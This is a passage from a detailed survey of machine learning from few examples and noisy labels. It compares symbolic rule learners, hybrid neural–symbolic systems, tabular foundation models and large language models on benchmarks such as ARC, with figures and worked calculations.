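3. The same combination of the *z* values must also equal zero. This gives one equation between known real numbers, in which the only unknowns are the signs and the whole numbers.
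4. Lattice reduction, a technique from 1982 for finding combinations with small whole-number coefficients, recovers the unknowns. Ordinary algebra then gives the weights.

The fourth step works because a false combination of small whole numbers almost never comes out at exactly zero. If every label is slightly off, though, the true combination doesn't come out at exactly zero either, and the learner can no longer pick it out from the many that come close. The method therefore tolerates only errors that shrink exponentially as *d* grows. (These errors are small inaccuracies in every label, unlike the flipped labels in most of the earlier examples.)

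For errors that are larger but still small, Song and colleagues proved that any polynomial-time learner would yield a fast quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. Nobody has proved that these lattice problems, or noisy parity, have no fast solution.

### Did the results of 2026 change any of this?

In 2026 several long-standing assumptions about hard problems turned out to be false. In October, Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI announced a similar result, but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it is no faster than exhaustive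 search on any input a computer could store.

This does not contradict the assumption about noisy parity, which is only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Blum and colleagues' algorithm already solves that problem in slightly less than exponential time.

Two other results come closer. Learning with errors is a relative of noisy parity in which the arithmetic wraps around at a larger number than 2 and each label is off by a small amount. Hu (2026), in *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples*, solves some versions of it with barely more than *n* examples, but the running time is still far above polynomial. Then, at the end of November, news came of a much faster quantum algorithm for lattice problems with extra algebraic structure. The hardness of noisy waves depends on generic lattice problems, which lack that structure, and Aaronson (2026), in *Now It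 Can Be Told*, reported that these were "apparently still standing". Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that three of the four papers Anthropic released support the security of lattice-based encryption.

None of these algorithms learns noisy parities in polynomial time. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) still describe the hardness of the problem as a foundational assumption of cryptography. They also note that it remains an open question whether random noisy parities are as hard as the hardest cases of some other problem. A proof that they are would make the assumption safer. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes this hardness to prove a new hardness result about learning.

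A fast algorithm for noisy parity would be important for cryptography, but it would not contradict Kearns's theorem. Learners that use only averages would still fail on parities, so the new algorithm would have to use individual examples in a way that tolerates wrong labels.

### How much ordinary data looks like a parity?

Parities are an extreme case because a learner that has found three of the four chosen bits still gets half its answers wrong, the same as guessing. In most practical tasks, each clue helps a little by itself. For example, a patient's age helps predict the risk of heart disease even without a blood pressure measurement. A learner can easily detect such clues by averaging over examples.

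Uniformly random inputs are also unusual, and parities are much easier to learn when the inputs are not uniform. Suppose each bit is 1 only 10% of the time, and the label is the parity of three chosen bits. The label is 1 in 82% of cases when a chosen bit is 1, and in 18% when it is 0. For an irrelevant bit, the label is 1 in about 24% of cases either way. A learner can therefore find the three bits one by one by counting labels, even with many labels flipped. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks learn parities efficiently under favourable assumptions about the inputs.

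The running time also depends on the amount of noise. With 100 bits and 1% of labels wrong, a random set of 100 examples is free of errors 37% of the time, so a few attempts at Gaussian elimination find the answer. The search becomes too slow only when the expected number of errors among *n* examples is large.

Some real tasks resemble parities. Checksums, error-correcting codes and ciphers deliberately mix their inputs so that no part of the input gives a clue by itself. Program synthesis can be difficult in the same way on a smaller scale, since a program with one wrong step may produce outputs no closer to the right ones than random guesses. A symbolic learner can learn such a task if its rule language is small enough to search exhaustively, such as parities of four bits chosen from 30. It can then score every candidate against noisy labels, and it needs only the modest number of examples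 that the ideal learner would.

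## Do hybrid systems combine the two strengths?

Neural networks tolerate wrong labels by averaging, so one idea is to build a rule learner that averages too. Evans and Grefenstette did this with ∂ILP (differentiable inductive logic programming). Other teams kept the two kinds of learner separate and gave the network the tasks that rule learners do badly, such as reading images or choosing a vocabulary.

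### Learning rules by gradient training

An ordinary ILP system either includes or excludes each candidate rule. ∂ILP instead gives each candidate a weight and trains the weights as a neural network does. For example, it might have to learn "less than" for the numbers 0 to 9 with background knowledge only of which number comes directly after which.

1. The user supplies a template, which fixes how many extra variables each rule may use and whether the rule may refer to relations that the system is still learning. The program writes out every rule that fits the template, always with two conditions.
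2. Two rules together define a relation, so every pair of candidates is a possible definition. Each pair has a weight, and a formula called softmax turns the weights into shares that add up to 1.
3. The program reasons forward from the facts. Known facts start with the value 1 and everything else with 0. In each round, the program applies every definition to the current values and averages the results according to the shares. It multiplies the values of a rule's two conditions, and if several routes lead to the same conclusion it keeps the highest value. It then merges the new value *y* with the old value *x* as x + y − xy.
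4. After a fixed number of rounds, the value of a statement such as "0 is less than 2" is the predicted probability that it is true. The loss is the cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that the system gave to the recorded label, and gradient training changes the weights to reduce it.
5. After 6,000 training steps, the program prints the rules whose share is above 10%.

Suppose only two definitions are left. Both contain the rule "X is less than Y if X is less than some Z and Z is less than Y". Definition A adds "X is less than Y if Y comes straight after X", while definition B adds "X is less than Y if X comes straight after Y". If A has a share of *w*, then after one round "0 is less than 1" and "1 is less than 2" both have the value *w*, and after two rounds "0 is less than 2" has the value *w*². When *w* is 0.5, this value is 0.25 and the loss on a correct label is 1.39. When *w* is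 0.9, the value is 0.81 and the loss is 0.21, so training increases the share of A. Definition A is one of the solutions that ∂ILP found.

A wrong label on that pair would push *w* down, but correct labels on other pairs would push it up. ∂ILP is also less able to memorise errors than an ordinary network, and Evans and Grefenstette describe it as "doomed to generalise". It has no weights for single examples, and its rules cannot contain particular numbers, so it can seldom fit one wrong label without changing its answers elsewhere.

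### Six tasks with wrong labels

To test this tolerance, Evans and Grefenstette flipped the labels of the same share of positive and negative examples and kept these errors fixed throughout training. The table gives the mean squared error on new facts, where zero is perfect and answering 0.5 to every question would score 0.25.

| Task | 5% wrong | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
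| Predecessor of a number | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.425 | 0.686 |
| Less than | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.486 |
| Member of a list | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.013 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Son of a person | 0.000 | 0.065 | 0.171 | 0.400 | 0.483 |
| Connected points in a graph | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.250 | 0.483 |
| Edge in either direction | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.302 |

The paper describes five of the six tasks as perfect with 10% wrong labels, although its table shows zero error on four and 0.005 on a fifth. With 20% wrong labels, errors range from 0.005 to 0.171, and ∂ILP still did well on three or four tasks but badly on "son".

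The number of positive examples probably explains some of these differences. "Son" had only three, and it was the first task to go wrong. "Predecessor" and "less than" both have 100 labelled pairs of numbers, but 9 are positive in the first and 45 in the second. With 20% of labels wrong, about 18 of the roughly 25 positive labels for "predecessor" are false, compared with about 11 of 47 for "less than".

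The six tasks in the noise test were also easy. With clean labels, ∂ILP solved all six in every one of 200 runs from different random starting weights, but it solved nine of the study's other fourteen tasks only in some runs.

Evans and Grefenstette write that a traditional ILP system's error "increases sharply as soon as there is a single piece" of mislabelled data, but they did not measure this. They ran their one symbolic competitor, Metagol, only on clean data, where it solved 17 of the 20 tasks and got stuck in infinite loops on the other three. The test on images of trains compared a hybrid, αILP, with symbolic learners under label noise, and αILP lost the least accuracy on one of the three rules.

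### Held-out pairs, memory and unlucky starts

A separate experiment tested learning from limited data with correct labels. Each example had two pictures of handwritten digits and a label for whether the first number was less than the second. A network already trained to recognise digits turned each picture into probabilities, and ∂ILP had to learn the less-than rule. Evans and Grefenstette withheld some pairs of numbers from training, so a learner might see 2 with 3 and 3 with 4 but never 2 with 4.

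"Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data" compares ∂ILP with a small network that received the same digit probabilities. A run counted as successful if it got at least 96% of the test pairs right, which is about the best possible when the digit network reads each picture correctly 98% of the time. The small network did worse as more pairs were withheld from training. ∂ILP's success rate held up even with 70% of the pairs missing, though some runs failed because of their starting weights however many pairs were withheld.

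The hybrid therefore gained some of the data efficiency of rules, but only for the last step of the task. The digit network had learned from MNIST, which has 60,000 labelled training images. People had also supplied the template and told the system that each picture shows exactly one digit. Evans and Grefenstette call the need for templates the key weakness of existing ILP systems, including their own. They tried searching all templates automatically, smallest first, but this took a large cluster of machines.

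Memory limits ∂ILP to small problems, because each possible definition needs its own copy of the intermediate values. In one of the paper's worked examples, with four objects, the two templates give 8 and 58 candidate rules, which combine into 464 possible definitions. By the paper's formulas, this requires storing fewer than 300,000 numbers. With 100 objects, the same templates would require about 2.8 billion, since the main term grows with the cube of the number of objects. ∂ILP accepts relations with at most two arguments, and allowing three would add another factor of 100.

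Gradient training can also get stuck. On "Fizz", which asks for the multiples of three and gives the numbers 0 to 6 as examples, only 10% of runs found a correct program. Running the system about 100 times and keeping the run with the lowest training loss works because a rule that fits clean examples nearly always generalises. With seven examples and one wrong label, the run with the lowest loss might have learned an incorrect rule, but Evans and Grefenstette did not test this.

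### Rules on top of an unreliable reader

Cunnington, Russo and colleagues (2021) kept the network and the rule learner separate in *NSL*. A network already trained to read digits outputs its best guess for each image and its confidence in that guess. The guesses become logical facts, and FastLAS, the rule learner that Santi and colleagues used for weather maps, searches for rules. Ignoring an example adds a penalty equal to the lowest confidence among its images, scaled up to a whole number. With a scale of 10, the penalty is 9 if the least certain digit has a confidence of 0.9, and 3 if it has a confidence of 0.3. FastLAS minimises the total penalty plus the length of the rules, so it ignores the doubtful examples first.

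The main task was to learn what makes a 4×4 Sudoku board invalid from 320 boards of digit images, each labelled valid or invalid. The researchers rotated every digit by 90 degrees on a growing share of the training boards. The digit network, trained only on upright digits, misread many of the rotated ones. The researchers then tested the learned rules on boards with the true digits filled in. At every share of rotated boards, the hybrid was more accurate than a deep network and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

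When fewer than half of the boards were rotated, the deep network needed 4,000 boards to match what the hybrid achieved with 320. Both received the output of the same digit reader, so differences in digit reading do not explain the gap. But FastLAS also had background knowledge of the board's layout, while the deep network had to learn the rows, columns and blocks. On a simpler task, classifying animals from 80 training examples, the random forest was slightly better than the hybrid at some noise levels.

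This is a gain in data efficiency with unreliable inputs, but every board was labelled correctly. Confidence scores would not expose a wrong label, because a board of perfectly clear digits gets a high penalty even if someone has marked it "valid" by mistake. Since all the penalties are finite, FastLAS should still be able to learn the right rules despite a few such boards, although Cunnington and colleagues did not test this. The confidence scores improved on a fixed penalty only when about 40% or more of the boards were rotated.

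*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) extends this approach to agents that learn by trial and error. In one task, an agent on a grid of 108 cells earns a reward for fetching coffee and then taking it to the office. Its position does not show whether it already has the coffee, so it needs some memory of what has happened. A reward machine provides this memory through the states "no coffee yet", "has coffee" and "done". The system, Prob-IRM, learns the machine from histories of sensor reports while a network learns how to move.

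Sensor reports about rare events are often false even if the sensor is good. Two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine, so if the sensor is right 99% of the time, a report of coffee is true only 65% of the time. Prob-IRM draws ten guesses at what happened in each history, in proportion to such probabilities, and gives them to ILASP as examples. The penalty for not fitting a guess is higher if the guess comes up more often. When the current reward machine predicts the outcomes of episodes badly, ILASP learns a new one.

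The researchers tested agents on six tasks with sensor reports that were right 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. Usually, only the first sensor that the task required was unreliable. For coffee, "80%" means a sensor that errs about once in 200 steps. Prob-IRM did about as well as an agent with a correct, hand-written machine, except at 80% on the hardest office task, where it failed on one set of maps. An older system that treats every report as correct did well on most tasks with perfect sensors and much worse with noisy ones. An agent with a recurrent network, which has to learn its own form of memory, never reliably solved the three office tasks, even with perfect sensors.

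When the agent had to visit places in a fixed order and sensor reports were 80% reliable, it managed sequences of three, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. The rule learner needs some error-free histories, and these become exponentially rarer as the sequence grows. Computing time grew as well. On the hardest office task with 80% reliability, ILASP took 27% of the total running time on average and 75% in the worst case.

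Prob-IRM labels each episode by whether it ended in success and assumes that these labels are always correct. The errors are in the events, so the method is evidence about tolerating input errors. It provides little evidence about learning from small datasets, since each round of training used about 33,000 steps of experience. People also had to list the relevant events and supply each sensor's error rate and an estimate of how common each event is.

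### Training a network to write the program

RobustFill, which Jacob Devlin, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the symbolic search with a neural network for the same kind of task as the Excel feature. The network takes a few examples and generates a program, one symbol at a time, in a small language for editing text. The researchers generated random programs, ran them on random inputs and trained the network to recover each program from a few input–output pairs. They also trained it on pairs with typing errors.

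On real spreadsheet tasks with clean examples, the network found a correct program 92% of the time, compared with 34% for the best earlier neural system. It still performed well when the examples contained typing errors, while a carefully engineered rule-based system failed. Through training on simulated errors, it had learned something like the weighting that Handa and Rinard later derived.

In use, RobustFill learns from a few examples and tolerates some errors in them. Both abilities come from earlier training on a vast amount of artificial data. The researchers had to design the programming language, the generator of random programs and the simulated typing errors, and there is no reason to expect the same tolerance for errors unlike those in training.

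### A language model that supplies the vocabulary

Most of these systems depend on a person to choose the relations that rules may use. *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (Yang, Wu and Yue, 2026) uses a language model instead. One copy of the model reads a few of the training descriptions and proposes a vocabulary, such as "is made of leather" or "touches". A second copy criticises the proposal, for up to five rounds. The model then translates every description into logical facts, and MaxSynth searches for the rules.

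The researchers tested this on two artificial tasks with descriptions in English. In "Shoes", the learner had to find out what makes a shoe suitable for business. In Zendo, the hidden rule concerns several pieces and how they relate. The main test had 80 training descriptions, with labels flipped at a rate of 10%, and 20 test descriptions with correct labels. Two rules generated the positive examples in each dataset. The table shows accuracy averaged over three datasets, as a range across four language models from 2024 and 2025.

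| Method | Shoes | Zendo |
|---|---|---|
| Language model supplies vocabulary, MaxSynth finds rules | 88% | 77–81% |
| Language model writes the rule as code | 95–98% | 47–60% |
| Language model writes the rule in words and applies it | 52–83% | 47–73% |

(One of the four models produced no usable result with the code method.)

On Zendo, using MaxSynth for the search helped considerably, and the choice of language model made little difference. On the easier task, the model that wrote its own code did better. MaxSynth's preference for short rules may be part of the reason. The paper's example of a learned program accepts any expensive formal shoe, whereas the true rule also requires black leather. Dropping a condition shortens the rule by one literal, and a small dataset may contain too few expensive formal shoes in other colors or materials for the added errors to outweigh the shorter length.

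Of the hybrids described here, this one came closest to being tested on both strengths at once. Yang and colleagues varied the number of descriptions from 50 to 200 and, separately, the share of flipped labels from 0% to 20%. With 50 descriptions, their system did about as well as its competitors did with 100. If they kept the usual 10% noise rate for that test, MaxSynth learned from 40 training descriptions, about four of them with wrong labels. The hybrid and the code method both became less accurate as more labels were flipped. The accuracy of the method that states rules in words stayed level, but was still lower than that of the other two at 20% noise.

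Nobody had to write a vocabulary by hand, but the setup made the language model's task easier. Yang and colleagues generated the descriptions from fixed sentence patterns that state every relevant property, while real reports often leave some out. They also gave the model sample vocabularies from other tasks and principles for designing new ones. The result of 77–81% on Zendo is still well below the 100% that MaxSynth reached in Hocquette and colleagues' version of the game, with a hand-written vocabulary, 100 examples and 20% of the labels wrong. The two versions had different hidden rules, so the vocabulary and the translation may account for only part of the gap.

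## Do large pre-trained models combine them?

Yang and colleagues could get a vocabulary from a language model because the model had already trained on a great deal of text. Such pre-training exposes a network to a large, general body of data before it learns a specific task. If pre-training can replace the knowledge that experts write by hand for a symbolic learner, a neural learner should also be able to learn from few examples.

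Large pre-trained models can learn a task from examples in their prompt without changing their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. A prompt might contain five film reviews marked "good" or "bad" and a sixth with no mark, and the model continues the text by adding the missing mark. In a network trained in the ordinary way, much of the tolerance for wrong labels comes from averaging many small weight changes. In-context learning changes no weights, so any tolerance has to come from what the model learned in pre-training.

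### Why practice on many tasks leads to Bayesian prediction

Suppose a network trains on millions of tiny tasks. The correct label is "yes" for even numbers in half of the tasks and for odd numbers in the other half, and 10% of all labels are wrong. In each task, the network reads three labelled numbers and predicts the label of a fourth. When two of the three labels fit "even" and one fits "odd", the hidden rule is "even" in 90% of cases, because 0.9² × 0.1 is nine times 0.1² × 0.9. If the fourth number is 8, its recorded label will be "yes" in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of these cases, so the network's average error is lowest when it gives "yes" a probability of 0.82.

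The Bayesian learner described earlier, which weights every rule, would give the same answer, though a real network only approximates its calculation. The network does this without a list of rules. It learns by reducing its prediction error over many tasks, and the mix of training tasks acts as its prior. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie, Aditi Raghunathan, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma proposed that in-context learning in language models works roughly this way. To predict the next word of a document, a model has to infer what kind of document it is, and the examples in a prompt are further evidence for that inference.

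On this view, a network's tolerance of wrong labels depends on its training tasks. If those tasks had only correct labels, the network would never see a prompt with conflicting labels, and training would not teach it how to respond to one. The prior also determines how much evidence an unusual rule needs. If 99% of the tasks used "even", the network would start with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of "even". Each label that fits "odd" would make "odd" nine times as likely relative to "even", so the prompt would need three more labels that fit "odd" than labels that fit "even" for "odd" to become the likelier rule.

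### Small tables and flipped labels

Tabular foundation models, which predict one column of a table from the others, are the clearest case because their developers choose the training tasks. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (Hu and Ghelichi, 2026) describes how one of them, TabPFN, was trained on millions of artificial tables. A program generated the tables from random networks of cause and effect and added defects such as missing values, outliers and useless columns. Given the labelled and unlabelled rows of a real table together, TabPFN predicts the missing labels in one pass.

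With very few rows, large pre-trained models do slightly better than the best alternatives. *TabICLv2* (2026) introduces a rival to TabPFN and compares both with other learners on real datasets cut down to 16 training rows. On classification, a recent version of TabPFN had an average rank of 4.00 and TabICLv2 had 4.11, where lower is better. Two methods that average the votes of many decision trees came next, at 4.49 and 4.91. XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones, had 6.57. Average ranks don't show the size of the differences, but the voting tree methods were clearly not far behind.

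*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. On clean data, TabPFN's score averaged 0.854 and XGBoost's 0.828. TabPFN also scored higher under all eight kinds of added or distorted data tested, although in one case the gap could have been due to chance. The gap was widest under a poisoning attack, which lowered TabPFN's score by 0.026 and XGBoost's by 0.046.

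The TabICLv2 paper tested tolerance of label errors on six binary datasets with little noise, replacing up to half of the training labels with random ones. Replacing half makes about 25% of the labels wrong when classes are balanced. TabICLv2 and TabPFN tended to lose less accuracy than the tree methods.

Hu and Ghelichi flipped up to 35% of the labels in artificial tables with 6,000 rows and 16 columns, only two of which were informative. TabPFN's performance did not fall. Its attention weights, which control how much each column influences the prediction, stayed concentrated on the two informative columns.

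That test was easier than it sounds. Flipping 35% of labels multiplies the number of examples needed by about 11, so 6,000 noisy rows are worth roughly 540 clean ones, which is still plenty for two useful columns. ROC-AUC, the performance measure, is the chance that the model ranks a random positive row above a random negative one. Random flips lower a model's confidence without changing that order, so ROC-AUC would not reflect the lower confidence. Hu and Ghelichi did not run another learner on the same tables. To explain the result, they hypothesize that the artificial training tables taught TabPFN to look for consistent relationships.

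Tabular models therefore have some of both strengths. They did well with 16 rows in one test and with many wrong labels in others, but none of these tests combined very small tables with wrong labels.

### When a model does not need the labels

Language models can seem remarkably tolerant of wrong labels because they have already learned much of the task in pre-training. In early experiments in 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell on a range of classification tasks, for all twelve models they tested. A model that can already recognise a favourable film review can pick up from the examples which labels to use and how to format the answer, without learning anything from how the reviews and labels are paired.

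In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues tested whether models rely on what they already know or learn from the examples in the prompt. They flipped every label, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, and the largest ones followed the flipped labels. The larger models learned more from the examples, so wrong examples could also mislead them more.

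To test tolerance fairly, researchers therefore need tasks that a model cannot do without the examples.

### Ten examples, up to three of them wrong

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns Over Principles*, gave language models ten examples of a hidden rule, of which none, one, two or three were wrong. The rule might be a cipher, addition in an unusual number base or an operation on lists, such as sorting or reversing. The researchers warned the model in the prompt that some examples might be wrong and asked it to write the rule as a Python function. They ran the function on ten new inputs and counted the puzzle as solved only if all ten outputs were right.

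The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when the models had to write the function without reasoning first. A Caesar cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. Atbash swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on.

| Model and task | All correct | 1 in 10 wrong | 2 in 10 wrong | 3 in 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Caesar | 68.3 | 75.3 | 75.3 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4o, Atbash | 48.0 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 22.7 |
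| GPT-4o, lists | 39.9 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Caesar | 50.0 | 24.3 | 15.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Atbash | 21.7 | 15.3 | 21.3 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, lists | 43.1 | 40.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 |

On lists, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both lost about a third of their score when three examples were wrong. On Caesar ciphers, DeepSeek-V3 lost more than three quarters of its score, while GPT-4o did better with one or two wrong examples than with none.

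The Caesar cipher examples contain enough information to find the shift, so a lack of information cannot explain the failures. There are only 25 possible shifts, and a single correct word identifies the right one. Even when three examples are wrong, the other seven agree on the same shift. A short program that tried all 25 shifts and counted disagreements would solve practically every puzzle.

Much of the loss came from answering without reasoning first. When DeepSeek-V3 could reason step by step, it solved 80.5% of the Caesar puzzles with one wrong example, compared with 24.3% when it could not. The wrong example lowered its accuracy by 4 percentage points with reasoning and 25.7 without it.

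Li and colleagues also tested a method that works more like a symbolic learner. The model generates one rule from each of several random subsets of the examples and one from the full set. A Python interpreter runs every rule on all ten examples, and the method keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. It then gives the model some of the remaining mistakes, prompts it to revise the rule, and repeats. With one wrong example, GPT-4o solved 57.2% of the list puzzles this way, compared with 36.9% when it answered immediately. Most of the gain came before any revision, since the best of the first rules already solved 54.0%. Across all the tasks, a wrong example lowered this method's accuracy by 2.1 percentage points on average, and that of the other methods by between 3.6 and 8.5.

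The language model proposes candidate rules, and the selection step picks the one that disagrees with the fewest examples (minimum disagreement). This can succeed only if the right rule is among the candidates. One cipher replaces the letters of the alphabet with the letters of a keyboard in order, so A becomes Q and B becomes W. Even with this method, DeepSeek-V3 solved only 11% of those puzzles and GPT-4o 9%.

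### The consistency score

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual puzzles, so Li and colleagues also report a consistency score, the share of puzzles with the same outcome, solved or unsolved, whether or not some examples were wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, solved 65 of 100 Atbash puzzles both with clean examples and with one wrong example in ten. With the wrong examples, it failed on 15 puzzles it had solved with clean ones and solved 15 others it had failed on. It solved 50 puzzles both times and failed on 20 both times, so its consistency score was 70%.

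On the 250 list puzzles its score was 87.6%. It failed 25 puzzles it had solved before and solved 6 it had failed, which cut its accuracy from 76.0% to 68.4%.

The consistency score reflects random variation between runs as well as sensitivity to wrong examples. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model might solve a puzzle once and then fail it with the same prompt. If DeepSeek-R1 had an independent 65% chance of solving each Atbash puzzle on each run, two runs on the same clean examples would agree on only about 55% of puzzles. Comparing two clean runs would show how much of the 30% inconsistency came from the wrong example.

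### Three correct examples

All of these language models are now out of date. The best evidence on their successors comes from ARC, a series of visual puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019 and the organisation ARC Prize now runs. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, and one hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle in the first version and 300 in the second. In the third version, the solver plays small games without instructions and must discover the rules and the goal.

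Scores rose quickly. The winner of the 2025 competition, which requires programs to run offline on limited hardware, reached 24.03% on the second version (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026, *ARC Prize 2025*). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the 2026 winner reached 91.25%. Large commercial models score even higher, according to a table from ARC Prize.

| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
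|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Earlier systems scored much lower on the second version than on the first. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) lists drops of 23% to 77% relative to the first score. GPT-6.2's score drops by less than 3%.

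The scores on the third version depend heavily on the software around the model. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software that keeps its reasoning from one move to the next, and 70.3% with the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The highest score with the standard set-up was 81.2%, from Claude Fable 5.2.

The games also directly measure how much experience a learner needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's number of moves with the median among people who completed the same level. With its reasoning kept between moves, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. Like a symbolic learner, it wrote down the games' mechanics as compact logical rules in a notation of its own, and with access to a code interpreter it built small programs that predicted what would happen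 next and checked the predictions.

Three examples are enough partly because each one is informative. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, whereas a ten-by-ten grid in ten colours has 10^100 possible fillings, or about 330 bits. A single pair can therefore eliminate nearly every wrong rule a solver might consider.

Many ARC solvers write explicit programs. In the "refinement loops" that Chollet and colleagues describe, a model proposes a program, software runs it on the example pairs, and the model revises the program until it reproduces every pair. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, used an open model whose agents write and test programs separately before a further step revises their answers. This system scored 87.22% on the competition's public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

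A loop that continues until every pair matches is a consistent learner, so one miscoloured cell in an example would make it reject the true program or change it to fit the error. Scoring programs by their number of mismatched cells would solve this, since the true program would miss one cell while most wrong ones would miss many. The models of 2026 have largely overcome GPT-4o's difficulty in finding a rule from a few clean examples. But every ARC example is correct and every game follows fixed rules, so high scores don't show how much accuracy a solver would lose if, say, one example in ten were wrong.

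### Learning or remembering?

A model that has seen a task in pre-training may recognise it from a few examples without working out the rule. Li and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-4o. With their search method and one wrong example, it solved 51% of the sums in base 8, which programmers use, but 5% in base 7 and 19% in base 9. It often mistook base-7 and base-9 sums for base-8 ones, and Atbash and keyboard ciphers for Caesar ciphers. DeepSeek-V3 solved at least 94% in all three bases, so not all language models have this gap.

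In Bayesian terms, GPT-4o behaved as if it had a strong prior for familiar rules. With such a prior, a model needs fewer examples to learn a Caesar cipher but more to learn Atbash, just as a symbolic learner's rule language suits some targets and not others. It is therefore hard to tell recall from learning by accuracy alone. Unfamiliar rules of similar difficulty are a better test, which is why Li and colleagues included them.

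The ARC scores raise the same concern. While checking Gemini 3 Deep Think, Chollet and colleagues found that it called the number 3 "green" and the number 6 "magenta", the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC or colours. They concluded that ARC data were well represented in the model's training. The official scores come from unpublished puzzles, so the model could not have earned them just by memorising answers to the public ones. But a solver that has practised on many similar puzzles has a good idea of which rules to expect, and Chollet and colleagues could not measure how much this helped the model.

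### Where the data cost goes

If pre-training supplies the prior, it may only have moved the need for data to an earlier stage. A model that learns a rule from three examples after training on a large share of the internet has used far more data than those three examples.

The count in this objection is correct, but the pre-training examples are shared among all the tasks that the model later learns. Suppose that pre-training takes a billion examples and reduces the number needed for each new task from 10,000 to 10. It then saves examples overall once people have used the model for about 100,000 tasks. Someone with a single task and 16 labelled rows benefits even before then, because somebody else has already trained the model. Symbolic learners also rely on earlier work, by the experts who write their background knowledge.

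TabPFN was pre-trained on tables generated by a program rather than on collected data. Designing that program took effort, and training took a great deal of computing time. The developers' assumptions about how tables arise play the same role as hand-written background knowledge, except that one set of assumptions serves every table.

Several teams have tried to solve ARC without massive pre-training, which allows a rough test of how much of the prior has to come from it.

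- Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a purely symbolic learner that searches for short programs, using hand-written detectors for basic patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, in about 30 seconds of processor time each.
- CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights, starts from random weights for each puzzle and sees nothing except that puzzle. Gradient training minimises a description length, the same kind of score that some rule learners use. It solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 4% in ARC-AGI-2.
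- Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on about a thousand puzzles. It solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of ARC-AGI-2.
- Faisal reports that a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

(These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little.)

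Much few-example learning is therefore possible without training on a vast body of text. But the best of these systems scored less than half as much on ARC-AGI-2 as the large pre-trained models. Hand-written and learned knowledge also seem to help with different puzzles. Case and Danger combined their program with the neural network that won in 2025, and the combination scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

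### Further training on few examples or with a bad grader

Developers often adapt a pre-trained model by changing its weights again, so averaging applies again. In fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of the new task. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A mistake by the grader acts like a wrong label.

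Pre-trained models can improve after training on very few examples. The winning ARC entries of 2024 and 2025 both fine-tuned a network on each puzzle's example pairs before answering it. In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem, which it attempted repeatedly. Its score on a standard test of 500 competition problems rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on about 1,200 problems. One problem cannot teach that much mathematics, so the training must mainly have brought out abilities the model already had.

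Fine-tuning can also avoid wrong labels altogether if a program produces the examples. Julien Pourcel, Cédric Colas and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer did this for ARC with a system called SOAR. A program that fails to solve one puzzle still correctly solves another, the puzzle whose output grids are the ones the program produces. SOAR relabels its failed attempts this way and fine-tunes the language model on them. Chollet and colleagues report that this improved the results of open models on ARC-AGI-1 by up to 52%.

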